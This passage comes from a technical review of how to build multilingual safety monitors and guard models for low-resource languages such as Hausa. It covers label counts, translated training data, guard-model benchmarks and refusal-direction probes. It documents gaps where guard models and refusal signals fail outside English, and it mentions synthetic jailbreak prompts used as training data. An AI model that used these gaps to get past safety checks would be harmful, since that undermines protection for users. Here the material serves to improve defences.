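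Training on English data first reduces the number of labels needed in the new language. After English training, XLM-T did as well with 20 Spanish labels as the Spanish-only model did with 100, and as well with 100 Portuguese labels as the Portuguese-only model did with 300. The 20,000 English examples therefore replaced only 80 to 200 examples in the new language, but the English examples already exist. Beyond about 200 labels the advantage mostly disappears, and at 2,000 the Spanish-only model was slightly ahead, at 0.84 against 0.82.

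*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Natural Language Inference for Hate Speech Detection* (Goldzycher, Preisig and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 20, 200 and 2,000 labels. At 200 labels, the models with English training (the right half of the table) scored within 3 points of the original results in every language. The models without English training matched the original results less consistently. In Portuguese, XLM-T scored 0.52 at 200 labels, where the first team had measured 0.67, and reached 0.71 only with 2,000. So 200 labels is a more reliable estimate of what developers need when they already have English labels for the same harm.

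A monitor with a macro F1 of 0.75 may also be less useful than that score suggests. In the Spanish dataset, where 41.5% of tweets are hateful, a monitor with 70% recall and a 20% false positive rate would get that score. On traffic where 0.16% of content is hateful, only about one in 180 of its alarms would be correct. The curves roughly show how quickly extra training labels stop helping, but a monitor may still be unfit for use when its curve flattens.

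### The price of five more points

Röttger and colleagues summarised each curve with a regression,

F1 = β₀ + β₁ ln N,

where N is the number of labels in the new language. Under this formula, every doubling of N adds the same amount, β₁ ln 2. For Spanish after English training, β₀ is 0.554 and β₁ is 0.036, so a doubling adds about 2.5 points whether it takes N from 10 to 20 or from 1,000 to 2,000.

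To raise F1 by d, a team has to multiply its number of labels by e^(d/β₁). For five more points in Spanish, the factor is e^(0.05/0.0363), or about 4, so a team with 200 labels needs about 800. For Hindi, where β₀ is 0.469 and β₁ is 0.0163, the factor is e^(0.05/0.0163), or about 21, so the same team needs about 4,300. The researchers had only about 2,100 Hindi tweets left after setting some aside for tuning and testing, so the Hindi figure is an extrapolation.

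The formula mostly overestimates the gains from larger samples. It predicts that going from 200 to 2,000 Arabic labels adds 9 points, but the measured gain was 4. For Portuguese, it predicts almost 5 points, but the gain was 2. The Spanish and Italian gains also fell short of the prediction, by smaller margins, and only the Hindi gain matched it. The formula explains 88% of the variation in scores for Spanish and 44% for Hindi.

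Röttger and colleagues conclude that teams should label a small batch, measure the gain, and only then decide whether to pay for more. They sampled tweets at random, and they expect that choosing them deliberately, as active learning does, would require even fewer labels.

### When more labels made the classifiers worse

All the scores so far come from test tweets that other researchers had collected in the same way as the training tweets. Röttger and colleagues also ran every model on Multilingual HateCheck, a functional test suite. It has around 3,000 written cases per language, covering different kinds of hate against seven groups as well as harmless messages that are easy to mistake for hate. For Hindi and Arabic the two tests gave opposite results. These are the scores of XLM-T after English training:

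| Labels in the new language | Hindi, own test | Hindi, HateCheck | Arabic, own test | Arabic, HateCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| 200 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| 2,000 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.31 |

A model that flags nothing scores 0.23 on HateCheck, so with 2,000 labels both models had stopped flagging most of the hate speech. Goldzycher and colleagues repeated the test and found the same decline.

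Röttger and colleagues attribute the loss to how narrow both datasets were. The Hindi tweets were collected through trending hashtags about Covid and Indian politics, and the Arabic ones through keywords about hate between Islamic sects. The models learned to recognise hate on those topics and to treat everything else as harmless. The low share of hateful tweets may also have contributed, because a model that has learned that hate is uncommon will flag less of it. Hateful tweets made up 12% of the Hindi dataset and 23% of the Arabic one, against about 70% of the cases in HateCheck. In the other three languages, where between 32% and 42% of the training tweets were hateful, extra labels lowered HateCheck scores by 0 to 6 points. If the low share did contribute, a lower threshold for flagging would recover part of the loss.

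The choice of English training data made a large difference. With 20 Italian labels, XLM-T scored 0.79 on HateCheck after training on the English examples written to fool classifiers, but 0.55 after training on ordinary English tweets. The Italian-only model scored 0.29. On the held-out tweets, however, training on ordinary English tweets worked better in four of the five languages when there were few new labels.

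The company could easily repeat the Hindi mistake. If it takes its first 200 Hausa labels from a week in which one gang is sending fake fertiliser offers, the monitor will improve on fertiliser scams, and a test set from the same week will show a substantial gain. Testing the monitor on a few dozen cases from elsewhere, such as the Hausa prompts in *AfriGuard*, could show whether it has become worse at everything else.

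### Labels the learning curves leave out

For each language, Röttger and colleagues set aside 500 labelled tweets for tuning and 2,000 for testing (300 and 1,000 for Arabic). A Spanish model trained on 200 labels therefore needed 2,700 in total, and the team points out that anyone budgeting for a new language has to count the tuning and test labels too. In Hindi, 12.3% of tweets were hateful, so a test set of 2,000 contains about 246 hateful tweets, just enough to measure a recall of 80% to within 5 percentage points.

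In *Transfer Learning and Distant Supervision for Multilingual Transformer Models*, Hedderich, Adelani and colleagues (2020) found that shrinking the tuning set along with the training set had only a small effect on the finished models. They worked with Hausa, isiXhosa and Yorùbá and cut both sets in proportion, down to ten training sentences and ten tuning sentences. They still measured the models on full test sets of several hundred sentences.

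The 200 labels also came from pools with a high share of hateful posts. A random 200 of the Spanish tweets include about 83 hateful ones, and a random 200 of the Hindi tweets about 25. At a prevalence of 0.16%, the company would have to label about 52,000 random messages to collect 83 scams. Dataset makers avoid this by searching for keywords and hashtags, which made the Hindi and Arabic datasets narrow. The company also needs a way to find likely scams, and it should combine several methods, such as user reports, keyword searches and the English monitor's own scores.

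Even so, training takes fewer labels than measuring recall. Giving each of 500 contexts its own 200 training labels would take 100,000 labels, fewer than the number of randomly sampled examples that would need labels to measure recall to within 5 points in a single context at the same prevalence.

### Why ten sentences are enough for some tasks

Few-shot transfer became popular because a few labelled examples raised scores very sharply on some tasks in other areas of language processing. *From Zero to Hero* (Lauscher, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2020) trained multilingual models on English, then added 10 to 1,000 sentences in other languages. The scores below are averages over languages for mBERT, an early multilingual model trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages. Three of the tasks concern words and their roles: working out the grammatical structure of a sentence, tagging parts of speech,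 and finding names. The fourth, natural language inference, means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

| Task | No new labels | 10 sentences | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical structure | 53.0 | 66.7 | 74.8 | 82.7 |
| Parts of speech | 67.2 | 80.2 | 87.1 | 92.6 |
| Names | 79.3 | 83.2 | 85.3 | 89.3 |
| Inference (sentence pairs) | 65.9 | 65.9 | 64.9 | 68.2 |

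Labelling ten sentences adds 13 points or more on grammar, while labelling a thousand pairs adds about 2 on inference. A safety monitor's task is probably more like the one in the last row, because whether a message asks for help with a scam depends on what the message means.

One reason for the difference is that a sentence tagged for grammar contains many labels. Garrette and Baldridge (2013), in *Learning a Part-of-Speech Tagger from Two Hours of Annotation*, gave a linguistics student two hours to tag sentences in Kinyarwanda. The student tagged 1,537 words in 90 sentences, whereas labelling 90 chat messages as scams or not would produce only 90 labels. In another two hours, the same student wrote a dictionary of 1,798 entries, giving the possible tags for common words. Software then extended each kind of annotation to unlabelled text. The resulting taggers were 71% accurate when built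 from the sentences and 79% when built from the dictionary. In Malagasy, the other low-resource language in the study, both kinds gave about 75%.

With so few labels, a single mistake can noticeably lower accuracy. In a control experiment in English, one annotator listed the word "to" only as a preposition, although the test data gave it its own tag. That entry lowered the tagger's accuracy by 2.3 points.

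The English training matters most for the harder tasks. When Lauscher and colleagues skipped it and trained mBERT on inference with only 1,000 pairs in the new language, accuracy was 40%, against 68% with English first and 33% for guessing. For part-of-speech tagging, skipping it made no difference. The English examples may teach the model what inference is, while the new labels only adjust it to the language. The English training also carries over better when the model's original training data included more text in the new language. With XLM-R, a larger multilingual model, accuracy on inference was 6 points lower in French than in English and 20 points lower in Swahili. Hausa, which has little web text, is probably closer to Swahili.

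### Which examples people label

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Few-Shot Crosslingual Transfer*, tested how much accuracy depends on which examples are used. They trained mBERT on English, then adapted it to the same target language 40 times, each time with a different set of examples. With one example per category, accuracy at classifying Spanish news by topic differed by about 10 points between the best and worst sets. When they kept the examples fixed and changed only the random numbers used in training, accuracy changed by 1 or 2 points.

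Accuracy varies less between sets as the sets grow. On Russian news topics, it averaged 72% without Russian examples, 77% with one per category and 82% with eight, while the standard deviation between sets fell from 4.3 points to 1.2. A company that tries ten Hausa labels and sees no improvement has therefore learned little about how much 200 would help.

Zhao and colleagues also found that the models learned mostly individual words from so few examples. After one German example per rating, a model for product reviews paid much more attention to "nicht" ("not"). It then gave the lowest rating to a two-star review of a watch that looked very nice but had failed within a minute. On the harder task of telling paraphrases from sentences that merely share the same words, extra examples barely helped and sometimes made results worse. A Hausa monitor with a few dozen labels could easily learn that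 the word for "fee" means a scam, which would be a serious problem in the farm-loan tool. Harmless examples that contain the same words as the scams should reduce that risk, and *AfriGuard* and *Qwen3Guard* both pair their prompts in this way.

### Mismatched categories and hand-written rules

Hedderich and colleagues found that English data does not always help in African languages. For finding names, training on English and then on ten labelled sentences in the target language improved F1 by at least 10 points over training on English alone. For sorting news headlines by topic, English training did not help, probably because the Hausa and Yorùbá datasets had categories such as "Nigeria" and "Africa" that the English dataset lacked. An English scam policy may have similar gaps, because Hausa-speaking users may encounter kinds of fraud that the English data has no category for.

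The same study compared hand labelling with rules, which were lists and patterns that native speakers wrote to label text automatically. For example, some rules looked up names in Wikidata, and another treated "ranar" ("day") as the start of a Hausa date. For names in Yorùbá, these rules plus 100 hand-labelled sentences did about as well as 400 hand-labelled sentences. With more hand-labelled sentences, errors in the automatic labels began to hurt performance.

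Whether writing rules saves time depends on how long it takes to label each example by hand. Annotators needed about a minute per sentence to mark names but six seconds to assign a headline to a topic. Writing the topic rules took two and a half hours for each dataset. In that time, one person could have labelled 1,500 headlines, more than the 1,340 in the Yorùbá training set. The rules alone reached F1 scores of only 49% in Hausa and 55% in Yorùbá. For short messages that a person can judge in seconds, labelling by hand is probably a better use of time.

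### Natural language inference as a substitute for labels

Inference models can also be used for other tasks, such as detecting hate speech. A developer takes a model that already judges whether one sentence follows from another, gives it a message as the first sentence and "This text is hate speech" as the second, and flags the message if the model judges that the second follows. The model needs no hate-speech labels to start, because it can be trained on large inference datasets that already exist. Goldzycher and colleagues used one with 393,000 training pairs, which earlier researchers had translated from English into other languages.

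This preparation reduced the number of labels needed. XLM-T almost always did better with it than with training on the new language alone, especially when labels were few. The preparation also helped in Portuguese and Italian, which the inference dataset does not cover. But 20,000 English hate-speech examples helped more in every comparison in Arabic, Hindi and Spanish. Using both helped slightly at 0 or 20 labels and not at all beyond that.

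Goldzycher and colleagues then added more sentences to correct typical mistakes. One checks whether the message concerns a characteristic such as religion, and others check whether the writer is quoting hate to object to it or using a slur about their own group. These checks improved results on HateCheck but mostly lowered them on real tweets, which is unsurprising because the designers had based the checks on errors from the English version of HateCheck. The checks were most useful when developers knew what kind of message to expect but had no matching English examples.

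The farm-loan tool is such a case. The company has English labels for scams in open chat but none for fraudulent loan advice. Its staff can still describe how a deposit on a real loan differs from a fee for a nonexistent one. Prompted classifiers now work in a similar way, using a whole written policy instead of one sentence.

### Whether 200 labels is still the right number

XLM-T is small by current standards, and newer experiments have more mixed results. In *How Many Labels Does a Language Need?*, Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026) measured 28 learning curves in African languages and found that the number of labels needed depends heavily on the task. Classification of news by topic reached 90% of its final score with about 400 labels. Classification of tweets by sentiment (positive, negative or neutral) was still improving with the full dataset in 11 of 12 languages. In Hausa, the macro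 F1 for topics was 0.74 with 100 labels, 0.84 with 400 and 0.88 with all 2,219. For sentiment it was 0.55 with 100, 0.62 with 400 and 0.76 with 14,172.

Their classifier is deliberately simple. It counts short sequences of letters and starts with no knowledge of any language, so it needs more labels than a pre-trained model would. They cite an earlier result in which a pre-trained model reached about 93% of its full score on the same news data with ten examples per topic. The contrast between classifying news topics and classifying sentiment is more informative than the absolute numbers. Keywords help a lot in identifying a sports story, but the same words can express praise or contempt. Hate speech and scam requests probably resemble sentiment in this respect.

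Vangala and colleagues also added the labelled data of all the other languages in each benchmark. With 25 labels in the new language, this raised macro F1 on news by 20 points on average. The gain had vanished by 800 labels, and in Hausa the extra data already lowered the score at 100. With the full training sets, it lowered the score in 9 of 16 languages. As with English hate speech, borrowed labels help when a team has few of its own but stop helping as it adds more.

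For abuse in African languages, 20 examples are clearly too few. *AfriHate* (2025), a collection of hate-speech and abusive-language datasets in 15 languages and dialects, includes results for SetFit, a method for fine-tuning small models on a handful of examples. The average macro F1 rose from 37% with no examples to 43% with 5 shots, 46% with 10 and 53% with 20, and was still climbing. The score for Hausa rose from 24% to 55%. Mistral-7B, a general language model from 2023, averaged 41% with 10 shots, but current models are far stronger, so that result is weak evidence of how well a prompted classifier would do today.

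A language model fine-tuned on English can still gain from several hundred labels in the new language. *Multilingual and Cross-Lingual Citation Needed Detection on Wikipedia for Lower-Resource Languages* (2026) deals with a harmless task, deciding whether an encyclopedia claim needs a source. A Llama model fine-tuned on English claims was 65% accurate in Uzbek, and 500 Uzbek examples raised this to 72%. The best prompted model, Gemini 2.5, reached 67%. Other small language models in the study did not benefit from the extra examples.

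Training on English labels can make a model worse in other languages if it could already do the task. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) fine-tuned a language model on English hate-speech data and tested it on HateCheck in other languages, where it did worse than the same model without the fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model recognised harmless text almost perfectly but did especially badly on slurs, which differ between languages. English data clearly helped XLM-T, which could not classify anything before it was trained on labels. A modern guard model or prompted classifier already has some ability in Hausa, and the company should check that English training does not reduce it.

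These results support 200 labels as a reasonable first batch for a pre-trained model, provided that the batch contains dozens of harmful examples from varied sources and that English labels exist for the same harm. They don't suggest that performance stops improving at 200 labels for every task. The experiments covered hate speech, topics, sentiment and citations, so a developer of a guard model would have to run its own test, for instance by training on 50, 100 and 200 Hausa labels and checking whether the last hundred still helped.

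### Dialects and mixed-language text

A language label such as "Arabic" can cover varieties that differ enough to need separate attention. In Vangala and colleagues' sentiment experiments, a classifier trained on Moroccan Arabic was tested on Algerian Arabic. It closed 72% of the gap between always guessing the most common answer and training on Algerian tweets. With 100 Algerian labels, adding the other languages' data raised macro F1 from 0.35 to 0.52, close to the 0.55 reached with all 1,651 Algerian labels. Moroccan gained only 2 points from the same treatment. Its training set was more than three times the size of the Algerian one, so it had less to gain from the Algerian data.

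The two dialects also had different results in *AfriHate*. Going from zero to 20 shots doubled SetFit's macro F1 in Algerian Arabic, from 27% to 54%, but lowered it in Moroccan Arabic from 47% to 40%. Some of this difference may be luck, given how much Zhao's results varied between small sets.

Nigerian Pidgin takes most of its vocabulary from English, and English labels were nearly sufficient for classifying news topics in Pidgin. A classifier trained on the other 15 languages, including English, scored 0.89 with no Pidgin labels, the same as one trained on all 1,060 Pidgin articles. For sentiment, where the data from other languages consisted only of tweets in African languages, the classifier scored 0.35 without Pidgin labels and 0.45 with all of them.

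High transfer scores can be misleading, though. A classifier trained on Xitsonga, a language of southern Africa, appeared to close 74% of the gap for Amharic sentiment, although the two languages are unrelated and use different scripts. It labelled most Amharic tweets negative, and 67% of the Amharic test tweets were negative. Before relying on a transfer result, a team should compare it with the score a monitor would get by giving every example the same label.

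Many people also mix languages within a message. The African tweets that needed thousands of sentiment labels were short, noisy and often mixed, but Vangala and colleagues did not separate the effect of mixing from the difficulty of sentiment itself. Guard models failed on Hindi in Latin script, which suggests that an unusual way of writing can be a problem even in a language with plenty of data. *When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026), which trains a hate-speech classifier on each of 14 languages and tests it on all the others, starts from the observation that language models still transfer unevenly. If one Hausa message in ten switches into English halfway through, a random batch of 200 contains about 20 mixed messages. Even in a batch chosen to contain many scams, only a few of the scams will be mixed messages. The company would have to collect mixed messages separately to find out whether its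 monitor works on them.

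## Experiments that replace human labels with translated or machine-made ones

The company already has labelled English scams, so the cheapest way to get Hausa training data is to translate them. Each translated message keeps its English label, so nobody has to label messages in Hausa. Most developers of multilingual guard models use this method and report good results in many languages, but they usually test on translated data too. Some of these models do much worse on cases that native speakers wrote.

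### Translating English labels

PolyGuard, a guard model for 17 languages, was trained on 1.9 million examples. These combine real multilingual conversations with human-checked machine translations of an English safety dataset, as Bansal and Mishra explain in *CREST* (2025). GPT-4o produced the labels, according to *CultureGuard* (Joshi, Paul and colleagues, 2025). The review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* cites several similar projects, including SEALGuard for Southeast Asian languages.

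A translation can change a message's meaning and make its label wrong. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a question about how to pick a lock, which became a harmless question about how to open the lock when translated into Hindi and back. To catch such errors, they translated every example back into English, had an English guard model label both English versions, and kept the example only if the labels matched. This check doesn't require anyone who reads Hindi, but it can't detect unnatural wording. If the translation system uses a word for "loan" that no Hausa speaker would use, the sentence may still translate back into English correctly.

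Translated data can also teach a guard model to treat a non-Latin script itself as a sign of danger if most of the examples in that script are harmful. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes multilingual data designed to prevent this. The company should therefore translate harmless messages too, especially honest questions about loans and fees.

### Thirteen training languages for a hundred

Bansal and Mishra, of the AI security company Repello AI, translated their training data into only a few languages and relied on cross-lingual transfer for the rest. To choose the languages, they translated a set of harmful prompts into 100 languages and ran the translations through XLM-R. They averaged the model's internal representations for each language and used a clustering algorithm to sort the languages into eight groups. They picked 13 languages with plenty of data, one or two from each group, including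 English, Hindi, Arabic and Swahili. They then translated the 30,000 training examples of Aegis 2.0, an English safety dataset with human labels, into the other 12 languages and fine-tuned XLM-R on all 13 versions.

The larger version of the resulting guard model, CREST, had an average F1 of 0.86 on the harmful class across six benchmarks in English. In 11 low-resource languages left out of the safety training, the average ranged from 0.83 in Icelandic to 0.86 in Javanese. The average in Hausa was 0.84.

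All the non-English tests behind these figures were machine-translated. The averages also understate the loss in Hausa because two of the six benchmarks, HarmBench and StrongReject, contain only harmful requests. A model that flagged everything would get a perfect score on them. On the Aegis 2.0 test set, which includes harmless messages, CREST scored 0.85 in English and 0.78 in Hausa.

Training on a related language worked about as well as training on the target language. In Assamese, a version trained only on Hindi scored 0.839, compared with 0.847 for a version trained on Assamese. In Sindhi, the Hindi version scored slightly higher than the Sindhi version, 0.861 to 0.856. But the Assamese and Sindhi training data were themselves machine translations, so the comparison doesn't measure how much labels from native speakers would add. The choice of source language also affected scores. Across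 15 languages of the Indian group, the Hindi-trained version averaged 0.86 and the Sindhi-trained version averaged 0.78.

Bansal and Mishra also tested CREST on two datasets with local safety judgements, and the results differed. On IndicSafe, the larger version scored 0.82 on the original Indian-language texts, slightly below its 0.85 on English translations of them. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, the larger version scored only 0.57 and the smaller one 0.69. PolyGuard scored 0.76 on the same dataset, and LlamaGuard, another widely used guard model, scored 0.27. Bansal and Mishra take CREST's weak result on Cultural Kaleidoscope as a sign that translated data leaves a gap.

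### Adapting examples to a culture before translating

Some English examples make little sense elsewhere, however good the translation. India has no Social Security cards, so a request for a fake one is an unlikely message there. Joshi and colleagues, at the chip company NVIDIA, built a four-stage pipeline that changes such details first:

1. A language model sorts the Aegis 2.0 examples into general ones and ones tied to a particular culture. About a quarter fell into the second group.
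2. Another model rewrites the culture-bound examples for each target culture. The fake Social Security card becomes a fake Aadhaar card, India's identity document. Four models label the new version, and the developers keep it only if the majority vote matches the original label.
3. Google Translate converts all the examples into eight languages. The team chose it partly because it does not refuse to translate harmful text.
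4. The back-translation check removes examples whose label has changed, and a language model's quality ratings remove the worst translations.

The team added 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and translated those too. The final dataset has 386,661 examples in nine languages. The table shows F1 on the harmful class as the team added each component. The average covers eight tests.

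| Guard model | Average | PolyGuardPrompts (requests) | XSafety | RTP-LX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on English only | 0.642 | 0.576 | 0.353 | 0.665 |
| Translation | 0.817 | 0.749 | 0.599 | 0.904 |
| With cultural adaptation | 0.828 | 0.789 | 0.629 | 0.899 |
| With jailbreaks | 0.831 | 0.794 | 0.628 | 0.900 |
| With quality filtering | 0.842 | 0.793 | 0.670 | 0.915 |
| PolyGuard, for comparison | 0.831 | 0.847 | 0.645 | 0.870 |

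Plain translation improved the score by more than 17 points, and cultural adaptation added one more. Most of that one point came from XSafety and PolyGuardPrompts, and PolyGuardPrompts is a translated test. Adaptation slightly worsened the score on RTP-LX, which *SingGuard* (2026) describes as real toxic prompts collected in several languages. The team's own test set, which counts twice in the average, came from the same translation pipeline as the training data. Joshi and colleagues also found that the model, when asked to adapt text, sometimes returned it unchanged or altered only surface details.

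Training on a few languages was enough to get most of the transfer to other languages. Training on English and Hindi alone gave an F1 of 0.71 on PolyGuardPrompts requests across 17 test languages. Adding Arabic and Japanese raised it to 0.79, and eight further languages added less than 0.005. But the test languages not used in training were languages such as Czech, Korean and Swedish, which have far more digital text than Hausa.

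Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *IndicGuard*, extended this dataset to ten Indian languages, with 25,007 training examples per language. They used Google Translate on the Hindi examples that the NVIDIA pipeline had adapted to Indian culture, so the "local" examples in Tamil or Malayalam are translations from Hindi. On a test set translated in the same way, their guard model had an average F1 of 0.88 on users' requests. On translated tests in six languages outside its training data, it scored 0.84 in Nepali, 0.83 in Assamese, 0.81 in Maithili, 0.79 in Sanskrit, 0.77 in Dogri and 0.75 in Konkani. The loss ranges from 4 to 13 points, even among languages of the same region.

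Bramhecha and colleagues conclude that culture-adapted examples and jailbreaks each improved their guard model, but their detailed tables don't show a benefit from either. Averaged over 11 languages, F1 on requests was 0.858 for the version trained only on general examples, 0.854 with culture-adapted examples added and 0.846 with jailbreaks added as well. This is only weak evidence that the extra data did harm, because the differences are small and the same mixture of data scores 0.88 in the main results. The summary they cite for their conclusion compares scores on different parts of the test set, and the score rises at the end because jailbreaks are easy to recognise.

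The same study tested IndicGuard on XSTest, a benchmark of harmful prompts and harmless ones that resemble them. IndicGuard flagged only 59% of the harmful prompts. The study also reports no false alarms, but this is almost no evidence about how often IndicGuard raises them, because the reported percentages are consistent with each other only if about one prompt in 400 counted as harmless.

### Labels from models and from a probe

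Models also do some of the labelling in these pipelines. The four models that checked the adapted examples also labelled the NVIDIA team's jailbreaks, and one of them, PolyGuard, was trained on GPT-4o's labels. IndicGuard then reused the data. A majority vote removes mistakes that only one model makes but keeps those most models share, and no Hausa or Tamil speaker checks for them.

Even when a dataset records a label as human, the annotator may have judged a different text. One Marathi example in IndicGuard is a request for help with an essay supporting the British Raj. The dataset labels it unsafe, in the category of identity hate, and lists the label's source as human. But the pipeline keeps the labels of the source data, so the annotator presumably judged an English prompt about something else.

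In label propagation, people label a small amount of data from the new context, and a classifier trained on those labels then labels more. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026) tested this on preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. The researchers took 500 pairs of answers in which people had marked the better one, and trained a linear probe on a language model's activations for those pairs. The probe then labelled up to 50,000 more pairs, which the researchers used to train the model.

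For four of five models, training on the probe's labels worked better than training directly on the 500 human labels. With the largest model, an AI judge preferred the answers from probe labels in 47% of comparisons and those from the 500 human labels in 29%. When the comparison was with 50,000 human labels, the outcome depended on the training method. With DPO, a common method, the probe version won or tied in only 33% to 39% of comparisons. It broke even with training on between 1,000 and 2,500 human labels, so the probe made 500 labels as useful as two to five times as many. That is a useful saving, but far smaller than the hundredfold one that matching 50,000 labels would have meant. With IPO, which tolerates wrong labels better, the probe version beat the 50,000 human labels for three of the five models, although some of the models produced broken text.

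A monitor would probably gain less from machine-made labels, because scams are rare, whereas one answer in every pair of preference data is the better one. Suppose a probe with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate labels 50,000 Hausa messages, of which 0.16% are scams. It marks 72 of the 80 scams and about 500 harmless messages, so only about one in eight of its "scam" labels is right. The company would have to check those labels by hand before training on them, but it would read about 570 messages instead of 50,000.

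Galatolo and Beloucif also found a possible problem with probing models after safety training. They compared activations for preferred and rejected answers in PRISM, a dataset of preferences from people in many countries. The two groups of activations had distinct centres in the original model, but the distance between them shrank or disappeared after standard preference training. If the same happens with judgements of harm, local norms may be harder to detect with a probe on a deployed model than with one on its earlier version.

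### Tests with native speakers' cases

A guard model's score can differ greatly between multilingual tests. *SingGuard* reports that the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, in the more lenient of its two settings, had an F1 of 0.84 on the translated PolyGuardPrompts and 0.52 on RTP-LX. Several other guard models also scored 15 to 35 points lower on RTP-LX. But PolyGuard and the NVIDIA model, which were both trained on translations, scored higher on RTP-LX than on PolyGuardPrompts.

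Sabadin and colleagues made the most detailed comparison with native speakers. In 11 languages, they tested five open systems: a list of offensive words, a toxicity classifier, two sizes of Qwen3Guard, and PolyGuard. They used cases from HateCheck and Multilingual HateCheck, which native-speaking experts had written or checked for each language. Each system had to rank implicit hate, which contains no slurs or insults, above harmless messages such as posts that quote an insult to object to it.

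The standard was the balanced accuracy of individual native-speaking annotators on the same cases. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of harmless cases correctly let through, and for a yes-or-no judge it equals AUROC. The table shows some results for the two larger guard models.

| Language | Annotators | Qwen3Guard 8B, AUROC | PolyGuard, AUROC | Qwen3Guard 8B, hate missed | PolyGuard, hate missed |
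|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 9% | 1% |
| German | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 16% | 6% |
| French | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 12% | 5% |
| Arabic | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 63% | 16% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 77% | 40% |

In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did reliably worse than the annotators. Three of the four exceptions are in French, where the annotators called 55% of the harmless cases hateful. PolyGuard missed little hate in most languages, but it flagged 57% to 69% of the harmless cases.

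Arabic and Hindi are among PolyGuard's 17 training languages, and Qwen3Guard's developers claim coverage of 119 languages. A guard model may therefore barely work in a language it is listed as covering. For Hindi, the script is a likely reason, because translation systems normally write Hindi in Devanagari while many people type it in Latin letters. The failure is not inherent to the language, since the toxicity classifier missed only 19% of the same Hindi hate, although it also flagged 58% of the harmless cases. Going from the small Qwen3Guard to the 8-billion-parameter version raised the average AUROC in the nine other languages from 0.65 to 0.81, but Hindi stayed at 0.54.

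Two of the three authors founded Tuteliq, a company that develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour online, and the third advises it, so they benefit if existing guard models look weak. But they tested none of Tuteliq's products, and they released their code and the systems' outputs. A more serious limit is that the guard models were not built to detect hate speech. The hateful cases come from only about 20 templates per language. None of the 11 languages is low-resource, so results in a language such as Hausa could be worse.

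### Refusal signals in four African languages

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, studied Hausa directly, along with Twi, Amharic and Swahili. They measured refusal signals inside language models and did not test monitors. Their dataset has two versions of each harmful question. Native speakers made the literal version by correcting a machine translation, and the localised version by rewriting the question as people in their community would ask it.

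The researchers averaged a model's activations over harmful English prompts and subtracted the average over harmless ones. The result, r_en, is the direction in which harm shifts the activations in English, and earlier research links this direction to refusal. They computed the same difference in Hausa, r_ha, and then the share of the English signal that remains:

retained share = 100% × (r_ha · r_en) / (r_en · r_en).

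A share of 100% means that a harmful Hausa prompt moves the activations along the English direction as far as a harmful English prompt does. In Mistral, Llama and Qwen2.5, the share for Hausa was between −1.6% and 1.0% for literal prompts and between −3.7% and −2.2% for localised ones. The share stayed below 10% in every combination of model and language except Swahili in Llama, where it was 27%.

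Literal and localised prompts shifted the activations in almost the same direction, with cosine similarities of 0.95 or more, where 1 means identical. In these models, then, changing the language mattered far more than changing from translated to local wording. This is somewhat reassuring for developers who train on translations, because the models represent translated and local examples similarly. Training only on English is a problem, however, because a linear probe that Oppong and colleagues trained on English prompts often gave harmful Hausa and Twi prompts a low probability of being unsafe.

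The models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters, and their developers had not trained them for safety in African languages. Larger models may transfer more of the signal between languages. The study also did not test training on translated Hausa examples, which might create the missing signal.

### Prompted classifiers outside English

A prompted classifier makes translated training data unnecessary, because the company can write one policy and apply it to every language. Joshi and colleagues tested this by giving general models the same instructions as their own guard model. On their translated test in nine languages, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters had an F1 of 0.846 on requests and 0.836 on responses, compared with 0.852 and 0.855 for the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter guard model. The general model, with no safety training labels, came within 2 points but cost much more to run. The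 team left out GPT-4o and similar models because the providers' safety filters blocked the test prompts. Azime and colleagues had the same problem with Gemini's filters when they tested African-language prompts.

Specialised policies can be harder to apply. Pakzad and Nissani tested three prompted classifiers for Mozilla.ai on advice to asylum seekers in *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*. They wrote 30 scenarios in English and made Farsi translations, which a person checked. Three chat models answered all 60 versions, and each classifier judged every answer twice, once under an English policy and once under a Farsi policy with the same content. Ideally, both policies would lead to the same judgements.

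The classifier Glider changed its score by at least two points on a five-point scale in 37% to 53% of cases, depending on which chat model had written the answers. GPT-5-nano, which gave only a yes or no, reversed its verdict in 10% to 21% of cases. FlowJudge changed in at most 3%, but mainly because it gave almost everything a high score. It scored Farsi answers up to 1.2 points higher than a Farsi-speaking annotator did, compared with about 0.4 for English answers.

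The explanations were unreliable too. Glider criticised one answer for misusing names that did not appear in it, and assumed in another case that the user was Syrian. Such errors were more common when the policy or the conversation was in Farsi. The test was small, with a single annotator, and GPT-5-nano is far weaker than current models. Still, keeping the policy in English even when the messages are in another language seems an easy precaution, since Glider's average marks were closer to the annotator's under the English policy in five of six comparisons.

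A written policy is especially useful for harms that depend on the domain. Advice to contact one's embassy is harmless for most travellers but can endanger someone who has fled their own government. A policy can state this in a sentence, just as the company's policy could describe an honest loan deposit. The company would then have to check that the classifier applies the rule in Hausa. *UbuntuGuard* (2026) provides a model for such a check. It contains dialogues in ten African languages, based on questions from experts, and each is labelled for whether the AI's answer follows a given policy.

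### What translation can and cannot carry

Translation should work best for harms that take much the same form everywhere, such as burglary or picking locks. Most of the company's scam data probably fits this description, because charging a fee for a loan that never arrives is the same trick in Hausa as in English. Sabadin and colleagues likewise predict that harmful acts, such as demanding payment or asking for secrecy, carry over between languages better than harmful words do. They did not test this because suitable test sets for scams do not yet exist.

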